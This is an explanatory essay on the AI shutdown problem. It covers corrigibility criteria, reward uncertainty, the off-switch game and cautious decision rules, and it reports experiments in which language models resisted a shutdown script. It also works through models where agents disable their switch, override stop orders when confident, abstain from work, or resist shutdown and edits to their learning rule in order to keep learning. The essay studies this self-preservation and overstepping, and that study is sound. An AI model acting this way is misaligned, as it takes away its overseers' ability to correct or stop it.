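# Reward uncertainty, deference to humans, and pessimism as a substitute for corrigibility

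## The shutdown problem and the ways of choosing under uncertainty

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can switch off when they want to, and that does useful work the rest of the time. It arises when an agent is capable enough to foresee a shutdown and interfere with it. One approach is to leave the agent unsure what people want, so that it can learn from a person's decision to stop it. Another is to make the agent cautious, or outright pessimistic, about its own objective. Other researchers argue that neither approach will reliably produce corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and that designers have to build it in separately.

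Saying that an agent "wants" or "knows" something is shorthand here. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that readers who object to these words substitute "acts like it wants" and "acts like it knows", and the arguments hold under either reading.

### Why a fixed objective is a reason to guard the switch

Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose only objective is to win games of chess will, without special precautions, resist being turned off. The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, because an unplugged robot wins no games. Stuart Russell's version, which Thornley quotes, is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the chess robot expects to win 50 games tomorrow if it keeps running, and puts the chance that its owner unplugs it tonight at one in five. If it leaves the plug alone, it can expect 40 wins on average. If guarding the plug always works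 and takes up the time needed to win one game, it can expect 49 wins by guarding. Writing a shutdown routine into the code does not solve the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, points out that an agent has a reason to delete the routine if it can rewrite its own code and work out how much the routine hinders its objective.

Thornley proved more generally that, under a handful of conditions on an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause that. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence the button later. How much this implies for real systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for human preferences,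 and that staying switched on can serve one goal while damaging others. The argument therefore needs premises about what the goals are and how much each weighs. He adds that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would go badly, so an agent that cares about the consequences may comply.

Experiments on language models have not settled this. Thorstad reviews a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*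 (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though that text normally takes precedence over what a user types. Yet when a DeepMind team told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. These tests all used 2025 models solving maths problems with little at stake. They are decent evidence that an order to finish a task can outweigh a vague notice of shutdown, but weak evidence about anything more serious.

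### The criteria for corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that designers should want an agent to be corrigible. Such an agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To allow for proofs, the paper narrows this broad notion to a single shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

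The model describes the agent's objective with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. The programmers have a first attempt at one, U<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes. The task is to build from it an overall function U that meets five criteria. The phrases in quotation marks are the paper's own:

1. Once the programmers press the button, U "must incentivize shutdown."
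2. It "must not incentivize the agent to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed."
3. Nor may it give the agent a reason to "press its own shutdown button" or to bring the pressing about in some other way.
4. It must give the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands."
5. In every other respect the agent should maximize U<sub>N</sub>.

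Soares and colleagues ban the agent from causing the button to be pressed because a designer who makes shutdown too rewarding gives the agent a reason to bring it about, perhaps by deliberately doing harm until the programmers press the button. Thorstad drops the ban from his own version of the problem, since he sees nothing undesirable in an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The rule about sub-agents covers cases such as an agent that writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, where stopping the agent is little use if the cranes keep running. Without the last criterion, the problem would be trivial, because a brick satisfies the other four.

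Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five. They most closely examined utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutdown so exactly that it gains nothing by influencing the button. Nayebi (2026) still starts from a paraphrase of their list. Other definitions differ slightly. Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, which doesn't require it to repair the button or keep sub-agents obedient. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, emphasize following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

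### Doubt about the objective, and why it can make no difference

So far the agent has been certain about U. Now suppose a garden robot is trying to do what its owner wants and is deciding whether to cut back an old hedge. It has three hypotheses about the owner. If the owner likes a tidy garden, cutting is worth +10. If the owner hardly cares, cutting is worth +2. If the owner is keeping the hedge for nesting birds, cutting is worth −20. Leaving the hedge alone is worth 0 in all three cases.

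The robot's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, say 50%, 25% and 25%. Then it sees the owner clip a different hedge. It takes this to be 70% likely from an owner who likes tidiness, 40% likely from one who hardly cares and 20% likely from one who is thinking of the birds. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and rescaling these so that they add up to one gives 70%, 20% and 10%. Those are the posterior, the robot's probabilities after it has taken the evidence into account. The expected value of cutting is the average of the utilities weighted by these probabilities:

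0.70 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × (−20) = 5.4

On the prior it was only 0.5. An expected-value agent picks the option for which this number is highest, so the robot cuts.

Systems that learn from human behaviour can do the same over whole reward functions, which assign a number to each situation or action rather than just to a single hedge. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from a uniform prior over reward functions and weights each by how probable it makes a person's demonstrated actions. The calculation assumes that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter sets how reliably. The hedge robot's 70%, 40% and 20% are likewise a model of the owner. Under misspecification, where that model is wrong or the true motive is not among the three hypotheses, further evidence need not lead the robot to the truth.

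One might hope that a robot with a spread-out posterior would at least behave more carefully than one that is certain. If it is an expected-value agent with nothing more to learn, it won't. A plan of action leads the agent into various situations, each with a certain expected frequency, and the value of the plan is the sum, over situations, of frequency times reward. The frequencies depend on the plan and on how the world works. They do not depend on which reward function is the true one. Averaging the plan's value over the posterior therefore comes to the same as averaging the rewards first and then evaluating the plan:

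Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R) × Σ<sub>s</sub> m(s) R(s) = Σ<sub>s</sub> m(s) × R̄(s)

Here m(s) is the expected frequency of situation s under the plan, P(R) the posterior probability of reward function R, and R̄(s) the posterior mean of the reward in s. Every plan gets the same score on both sides, so a plan that is best under the full posterior is also best under the mean reward. A proof in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on this step. In the hedge example, the robot with three hypotheses behaves exactly like a robot that is certain cutting is worth 5.4. The 10% chance of wrecking a nesting site affects the robot's behavior only through this average.

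The step fails if the agent can still learn about the rewards before it acts, because its plan can then respond to what it learns, and the frequencies depend on which reward function is true. Without that chance to learn, uncertainty gives an expected-value agent no reason to hold back. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the case where the agent can learn, and its agent treats a person's use of the off switch as evidence about the reward.

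### Two cautious rules

There is another way to make the spread of the posterior count, which is to give up on the plain average. The tail average, whose name in finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. To compute it for the hedge with α at 15%, line up the possibilities from worst to best and stop once they add up to 15% probability. That takes in all of the nesting-birds hypothesis (10%) and a further 5% from the owner who hardly cares:

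(0.10 × (−20) + 0.05 × 2) / 0.15 ≈ −12.7

Under the worst-case rule, an agent scores each option by its lowest value across a set of plausible hypotheses and picks the option with the highest score. With all three hypotheses in the set, cutting scores −20.

| Option | Expected value | Tail average (worst 15%) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the hedge | +5.4 | −12.7 | −20 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

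Under both cautious rules, the robot leaves the hedge alone. A robot certain that cutting is worth 5.4 would cut the hedge under either rule, because all its outcomes are the same. So the mean no longer determines what the robot will do. The main attraction of caution as a safety measure is that doubt about the objective affects the robot's behavior even when there is nothing left to learn.

How cautious the robot is depends on settings that someone has to choose. The tail average for cutting turns positive once α passes 46%. The worst-case rule is even more sensitive. If the designer admits only hypotheses with a probability above 10%, the hypothesis about the birds is excluded, the worst remaining result is +2, and a robot using this rule starts cutting. The cautious rules can also ignore large gains. If the tidy-minded owner valued the job at +1,000 instead of +10, the expected value would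 rise to about 698, but neither cautious score would change.

### Three things called risk aversion

People use "risk aversion" for at least three different attitudes, and only one of them is about what the agent is for.

An agent with a fixed objective can still be averse to risk in chance outcomes, and the chess robot shows that this can make the shutdown problem worse. By expected value, guarding the plug beat leaving it alone by 49 games to 40. Suppose the robot instead ranks its options by their worst 15% of outcomes. If it leaves the plug alone, it has a one-in-five chance of being unplugged, so the worst 15% are all nights on which it loses power, and that option scores 0 against 49 for guarding the plug. Because shutdown is the bad outcome for this robot, greater risk aversion gives it more reason to prevent shutdown.

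Aversion to risk in resources is different, and is compatible with maximizing expected utility. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money it holds, an even chance of 100 units or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 units for certain. The agent therefore turns down many gambles that would increase its expected money. Its caution comes entirely from the shape of its utility function, and it has no doubt that the function is the right one.

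The hedge robot is cautious about its own objective. It knows exactly what the shears will do, but not whether the owner would mind. This kind of risk aversion, of which pessimism is the worst-case form, might bear on shutdown because it gives heavy weight to the possibility that the agent is pursuing the wrong thing.

### Behaviour and disposition

In the calculation above, the cautious robot left the hedge alone without asking anybody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort an agent's possible moves by the role each leaves for the human, and this section uses the same division. An agent defers when it proposes an action, waits, and carries out the human's decision to allow or stop it. It bypasses when it acts without giving the human a chance to stop the action. It abstains when it does nothing, or switches itself off, without asking.

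Abstaining is easy to mistake for deferring, since either may leave the hedge uncut. But if the owner wants it cut, a robot that defers will cut it and one that abstains won't. Abstaining may often be the safest mistake an agent can make, but it takes the decision away from the owner, much as bypassing her does. If the robot abstains by switching itself off, it also violates the ban on an agent pressing its own shutdown button.

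These all describe what an agent does on one occasion. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept shutdown and correction, and not to prevent them, even when the agent's objective or beliefs contain errors. Two robots might both ring the owner's bell before cutting, one because its posterior makes her answer worth having, the other because it will accept her "no" whatever its posterior is. They behave identically on that occasion but differently when the posterior is confident, and the difference matters most when the posterior is also wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown button exists for this case, in which every other assurance has failed.

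Soares and colleagues already doubted in 2015 that uncertainty about the utility function would make an agent corrigible. Caution adds a decision rule they did not consider, under which uncertainty still affects the agent's choices after it has stopped learning. But a cautious agent still relies on its own hypotheses and its own model of the human, so it can guard only against the errors that those include. Can caution about the objective replace corrigibility, or does it only produce the same behaviour in favourable cases?

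## The case that an agent unsure of its objective will defer

The hedge robot made its decision alone because it had no way to ask. Suppose it can now tell the owner what it plans and wait for her answer, and that she knows what she wants. If she likes a tidy garden or hardly cares, she says yes, and cutting is worth +10 or +2. If she is keeping the hedge for the birds, she says no, and the robot gets 0 instead of −20. On the robot's posterior, asking is worth

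0.70 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 0 = 7.4

compared with 5.4 for cutting without asking. No rule tells this robot to respect the owner's decision. It asks because it maximizes expected value, and her answer rules out the one case in which cutting would be a mistake.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this reasoning into a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering a single action, whose utility to the human is U. It tries to maximize her utility but has only a probability distribution over U. She knows U, though she could not have written down her utility function for the robot in advance.

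The robot moves first, and can defer, bypass her (for example by disabling its off switch) or abstain by switching itself off. If it defers, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human would allow the action | Human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Bypass | U | U |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice affects the result only in the first row. The robot's doubt about U can be about the world rather than her values. Even if it knew her utility function exactly, it could lack a fact that she has and so propose something she knows would be disastrous.

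Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Without asking, the best the robot can do is the larger of E[U], from acting, and 0, from abstaining. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, it bypasses her when E[U] is positive and abstains when E[U] is negative.

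The argument depends on π varying with U. Suppose instead that random power failures determined whether the action went ahead, so that it did so with a fixed probability p whatever the value of U. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. A robot therefore gains nothing by waiting if it believes its owner's decision is unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to utility indifference, whereas they wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

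### Why a rational human's answer is worth having

Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational, in the narrow sense that she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Δ is therefore never negative, which means deferring is never worse than the alternatives.

For the second half of the theorem, compare deferring with each alternative separately. Deferring beats bypassing by the expected harm that she prevents, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. It beats abstaining by the expected benefit that she lets through, which is the probability that U is positive times the average gain. The robot's incentive is the smaller of the two:

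Δ = min( P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] )

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and deferring is strictly best. In the hedge example, the first term is 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is the gap between 7.4 and 5.4. The second term is 7.4, so the robot also has no reason to switch itself off, which meets a requirement set by Soares and colleagues.

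Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent can observe some evidence before choosing among its options. The expected value of observing first is the value of the best option given each possible piece of evidence, averaged over the evidence. This is at least as high as the expected value of the option that looks best now, because the agent can still pick that option whatever it observes. In the off-switch game, the evidence is a human's yes or no. If the human is rational, a robot that listened to her and then decided for itself would act after a yes and stop after a no, so obeying her gives the same result. Neth points out that the results can differ if her answers can mislead, because a robot that defers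 gives up the option of acting after a no.

Good's theorem also has conditions. The agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and the evidence must be free. Delay or expense would break the last condition, and Neth notes that a proposal might also break it by changing what the person prefers.

### The hotel example

Neth recounts an example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI and control. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Rob considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely for booking, so booking is worth 10 on average. An agent that maximizes expected value and has only those two options books the room.

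If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that the hotel is good for Alice and she accepts, in which case its utility lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. In the other 40% of cases she refuses and the result is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8 more than booking outright, because asking avoids the bookings that would have been bad for her, which have a 40% chance and an average loss of 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

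In Neth's second version Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with U uniform between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as Theorem 1 requires, but the gain has shrunk from 8 to half a unit. The last row of the table continues the pattern one step further:

| Range of U | Chance that booking is bad | Bypass | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
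| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

The incentive to defer falls much faster than the doubt. Cutting the chance of a bad booking from 40% to 1% makes Δ 1,600 times smaller, because the average size of the loss shrinks along with its probability. Theorem 1 guarantees that Δ is above zero but not that it is large. If asking Alice reduced the payoff by one unit of utility, say because the price of the room goes up while she decides, Rob would ask in the first case and book without her in the other two. But the size of the possible loss also matters, so an agent that is 99% sure of a plan still has a strong reason to ask if the remaining 1% contains a catastrophe.

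### What changes when the human can err

Now suppose the robot is certain of U. Averages over its beliefs disappear, and the incentive becomes

Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is 0 or more
Δ = U × π(U) if U is negative

The published paper swaps these two cases. Neither expression can be above zero, and unless U is 0, each equals zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. This gives Corollary 1, that an agent certain of U will defer only to a rational human. Even then it gains nothing by deferring, so the slightest loss from waiting would lead it to act without her or abstain. If the agent is certain that an action is worth 40 and believes the human would wrongly stop it one time in twenty, deferring lowers its expected payoff by 2, so it acts without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the human's preferences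 and assumes she is good at acting on them.

To see how these trade off, they model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/λ</sup>)

The parameter λ sets how error-prone she is. At λ = 0 she is rational, and as λ grows she approaches a coin flip. With λ = 5 she allows an action worth 5 about 73% of the time and one worth 20 about 98% of the time. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives

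Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction is any decision that overrides what the robot would have done by itself, which means stopping the action when μ is positive or allowing it when μ is negative. The proof uses one standard fact about normal distributions, that E[U π(U)] equals μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. Subtracting max(μ, 0) from this and collecting the terms in μ gives the formula.

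The second term, |μ| Pr(correction), is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections came just as often but had nothing to do with U. The first term is what it gains because her corrections do track U. This gain is the robot's uncertainty σ² times the average of π′, the slope of π, which measures how much more willing she becomes to allow the action as its value rises. If that slope is negative on average, so that she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the robot never defers to her. If μ is 0, the second term vanishes and the robot defers to this kind of error-prone person however large λ is.

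If μ is 10 and λ is 5, a robot with a standard deviation σ of 20 gains about 6.57 from the first term and loses about 3.24 to the second, so Δ is about 3.3 and it defers. If σ is 5 instead, the figures are about 0.58 and 1.55, so Δ is about −1 and the robot acts without asking. The person and her error rate at any given U are the same in both cases, so the change comes only from the robot's greater confidence.

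Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether the car is doing it. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited capacity to reason. Withholding the switch looks right because we agree with the car about the route and the passenger. But the formula contains only the robot's beliefs, so a car that mistook a competent adult for a toddler would withhold the switch from her too.

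### Why designers can't just add doubt

Greater variance raises Δ, so a designer might want to make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a modified game, where a designer builds a robot for a customer whose preferences are unknown but come from a known population. The robot receives a noisy signal of how much this customer would value the action. The designer can program the robot to treat the signal as noisier than it is, which widens its posterior.

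The robot's incentive to wait went up, as intended, but beyond a certain point the value it produced for the customer went down. That value peaked when the robot's variance matched that of the correct posterior, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Suppose a robot can propose one of five jobs. One is worth 10 to the customer, the other four are harmful, and the robot's evidence identifies the right one 80% of the time. The customer turns down every harmful proposal, so the robot does no damage even if it disregards its evidence. But a robot that disregards its evidence and proposes a job at random produces an average value of 2, compared with 8 for one that trusts the evidence.

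Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers should represent the uncertainty accurately. This is sensible engineering advice, but it limits how much designers can rely on uncertainty for safety. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that much uncertainty may not be enough to make it defer. In the model, the robot's only further evidence about U is the human's decision, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

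### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Theorem 2 relies on normally distributed beliefs and one particular pattern of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) try to remove both restrictions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Game theory assumes rational players, so they model an erring human as a rational player who maximizes U with some probability and −U otherwise. The robot doesn't know which she is maximizing. The two players' interests coincide if it is U, and the game is zero-sum if it is −U.

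In their analysis, the robot's decision depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. Once a misprint in their corollary is put right, bypassing beats deferring exactly when

P(good) × P(she wrongly stops it) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she rightly stops it) × average loss

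The robot compares the good its owner would block with the harm she would prevent. In the hedge example, the expected gain from the good cases is 7.4, and the expected loss from the bad case, where she is keeping the hedge for the birds, is 2. If she refuses 90% of the time in the bad case, her veto prevents 1.8 units of expected harm. If she also wrongly refuses 10% of the time in the good cases, her veto blocks 0.74 units of expected gain, so the robot should ask. If she wrongly refuses 25% of the time, it blocks 1.85 units, so the robot should cut without asking.

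This condition is easier to apply than Theorem 2 because it doesn't assume a bell curve, but it is not quite as general as Wängberg and colleagues claim. Five numbers are enough only if the owner's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake, both within the good cases and within the bad ones. Suppose she never errs when she wants a tidy hedge but says no half the time when she hardly cares. The true loss from her mistakes is 0.20 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2, but the condition uses her average error rate across the good cases, about 11%, and gives a loss of about 0.82. People tend to take more care over things that matter to them, and for such people the condition makes deferring look worse than it is.

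*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. The human sends the robot information about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. Under several models of limited rationality, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will. Benavoli and colleagues also attach a shutdown instruction to each act and give the robot explicit moves that block or cause its own shutdown, which brings the problem closer to the one Soares and colleagues posed.

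### What trained agents have shown

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function but only the human knows what it is. For years researchers could solve only toy versions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the builder sees the blueprint. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier work. The method trains a neural network to predict the goal and the builder's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead through possible sequences of moves.

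The assistant worked well. With a simulated builder, it placed about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving this assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. Participants were impressed by how this assistant responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often infer the mistake and remove the other misplaced ones.

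That is good evidence for one part of the off-switch argument, that an agent trained in an assistance game can treat a person's intervention as information about the goal and change course. The result is not evidence that the agent lets people stop it. The assistant could move, place a block, break a block or wait. It had no off switch to disable and no way to propose an action for approval, so it could neither defer to a person nor bypass them as the off-switch game defines those choices. A builder could undo the assistant's work but couldn't command it to stop.

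Two of Laidlaw and colleagues' failed attempts also bear on deference. They first tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learned to build little or nothing, apparently because most of its early attempts at placing blocks were wrong and lost reward. This resembles abstaining, but it came from poor learning, not well-founded doubt. To make the assistant more active, they then rewarded it only for its own actions. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain a reason to prevent the human from acting so that it can act instead. They did not report that any assistant did this, but a change made for practical reasons had removed the shared reward on which the argument for deference depends.

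More recent work uses "corrigible" for something narrower than accepting shutdown. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot and a human who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that the human builds as if alone, so a block at the side fits either goal. If the robot initially assigns a 20% probability to the first shape and the human puts a block at the side, that probability rises only to 33%. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the second shape. It would also have completed the second shape if the human had started on top. A human who wants the first shape therefore cannot redirect a robot that initially assigns more than a two-thirds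 probability to the second.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. A human who wanted the second shape would have built on top to show this. If the human is close to fully rational, the robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before. The problem they address shows how much the off-switch game assumes by letting the human give a clear yes or no. A robot can be uncertain and attentive to its user and still be impossible to redirect if it cannot interpret any of her moves as an objection.

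*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. It judges them by regret, the shortfall in total reward compared with the best joint strategy in hindsight, which does not measure whether the assistant would accept being stopped. Existing shutdown tests for language models don't examine agents trained in assistance games. For example, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the off-switch argument, one that gives an agent trained in assistance games the option to disable its switch or act without asking.

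## The objection that deference ends with confidence or a wrong model

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because the human's answer might change what it does. As the robot learns more about the human, it gains less from each answer, and if it has learned the wrong things, it may expect to gain nothing. Critics have raised both objections, and how serious the first is depends largely on whether the robot has learned the wrong things.

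### How learning shrinks the incentive

Suppose a robot believes that an action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ. The human is rational and her answers are free. Acting without her is worth 1, so the robot's incentive to defer is the expected harm that she prevents:

Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that U is negative. Theorem 2 reduces to this when λ = 0. At σ = 1 the two terms are 0.242 and 0.159, so Δ is about 0.083. At σ = 0.25 the terms nearly cancel, and Δ is about 0.000002.

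| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ | Does the robot ask if asking costs 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | No |

Getting from the top row to the bottom one takes only fifteen observations if each gives the robot a reading of U with noise of standard deviation 1 and the readings average 1. The incentive is still above zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but a loss of one thousandth of the action's expected value is now more than 500 times as large as the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same decline, with Δ going to 0 as σ does for every mean they tried.

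In practice, asking always has a downside. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games), Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would be safe but practically useless. They conclude that the best robot will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking, though it may still shut off if someone tells it to. They suspect that this is closer to what people want than strict corrigibility.

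But a confident robot might also disobey an order it didn't ask for. If the human gives the wrong order more than about once in 560,000 decisions, the robot with σ = 0.25 ignores all her orders to stop, because it expects to lose more by obeying the mistaken ones than it would save by obeying the correct ones.

These numbers depend partly on the assumption of a normal distribution, which gives almost no probability to disasters. If the robot also saw a 1-in-10,000 chance that the action had a utility of −1,000, and expected a rational human to recognize the danger, that would add 0.1 to Δ, more than the entire incentive in the top row. A well-informed robot can therefore have a good reason to ask, provided it still gives non-negligible probability to some hypothesis under which its action would do great harm. Whether it does depends on its prior and on how it interprets the evidence.

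Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U from anything besides the human's decision, it might have a reason to disable the switch and learn what it can elsewhere before deciding whether to act.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that caveat defeats the whole approach. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument with an example. An AI considers three utility functions, U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, each with a probability of one third. They differ so much that no outcome comes close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that human behavior tracks the true function. If the true function is U<sub>2</sub>, for example, people left to themselves will bring about an outcome v<sub>2</sub> that is fairly good by U<sub>2</sub>,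 though perhaps not as good as the AI could achieve.

The AI starts to favor U<sub>1</sub> and acts on it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U<sub>1</sub> is wrong and gives the other two 50% each. It could carry on with U<sub>1</sub>, switch to U<sub>2</sub>, switch to U<sub>3</sub>, pursue the average of the last two, or shut down and leave the rest to people. If m is the best outcome it can reach by pursuing the average, it will choose to shut down when

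½ U<sub>2</sub>(m) + ½ U<sub>3</sub>(m) < ½ U<sub>2</sub>(v<sub>2</sub>) + ½ U<sub>3</sub>(v<sub>3</sub>)

Suppose, for illustration, that two reward functions are equally likely, that the AI would score 100 by optimizing for the true one and 0 by optimizing for the wrong one, and that no compromise beats guessing. The left side, the AI's expected score, is then 50. If people would score 60, the AI shuts down even though it is a much better optimizer, because people don't have to guess. With ten equally likely functions, the AI's guess would be worth only 10, so it would shut down if people would score more than 10. The result depends on compromises being poor. In Arbital's counterexample, an AI thinks the true goal is either paperclips or staples, and it will probably do better by filling the universe with half of each than by leaving it to people.

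The problem is that the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, study people until it has nothing more to learn, and then pursue what it concludes they want. If it expects to identify the right function 90% of the time, this option has an expected value of 90. Any accuracy above 60% makes it better than shutting down. If the AI can foresee that it will learn this much, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

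Freedman and Gleave found a simpler case of the same thing by extending the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, *a* and *b*. In the first round it proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut off. It correctly infers that *a* is harmful, but *b* might still be worth doing in the remaining 99 rounds. If *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a round, then staying on, doing nothing this round and asking about *b* in the next is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting off is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

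They repair this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. If the human still chooses to shut the robot off, the robot can infer that no other action is worth staying on for. This assumes that she has compared shutdown with everything else the robot might do. The programmers in the Arbital example have not made that comparison. They are running for the button because U<sub>1</sub> is going badly, so the AI can reasonably take their haste as evidence against U<sub>1</sub> rather than as a judgment on whether it should stay on and learn more.

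Designers might try to remove the sixth option by giving the AI a prior under which it cannot learn which function is true. Arbital argues that this also removes the reason to defer. The AI was willing to shut down only because it thought people would do what suits the true function, and if they would, it can learn the function by watching them. If people would instead behave in much the same way whichever function was true, their behavior would have to be tolerably good by all the functions, and a more capable AI could probably find something better by all of them. If the AI's doubt had no connection with human behavior, it could learn nothing from people and would have no reason to defer to them.

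Once the AI has finished learning, it acts as if it had a single fixed utility function, T, even if it still has doubts, for the same reason that the hedge robot with three hypotheses acted as if it were certain that cutting was worth 5.4. This is fine if T matches what people want, but otherwise the designers again have an agent with a fixed and mistaken objective. The AI also has a reason to stop them from editing its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a utility function other than T.

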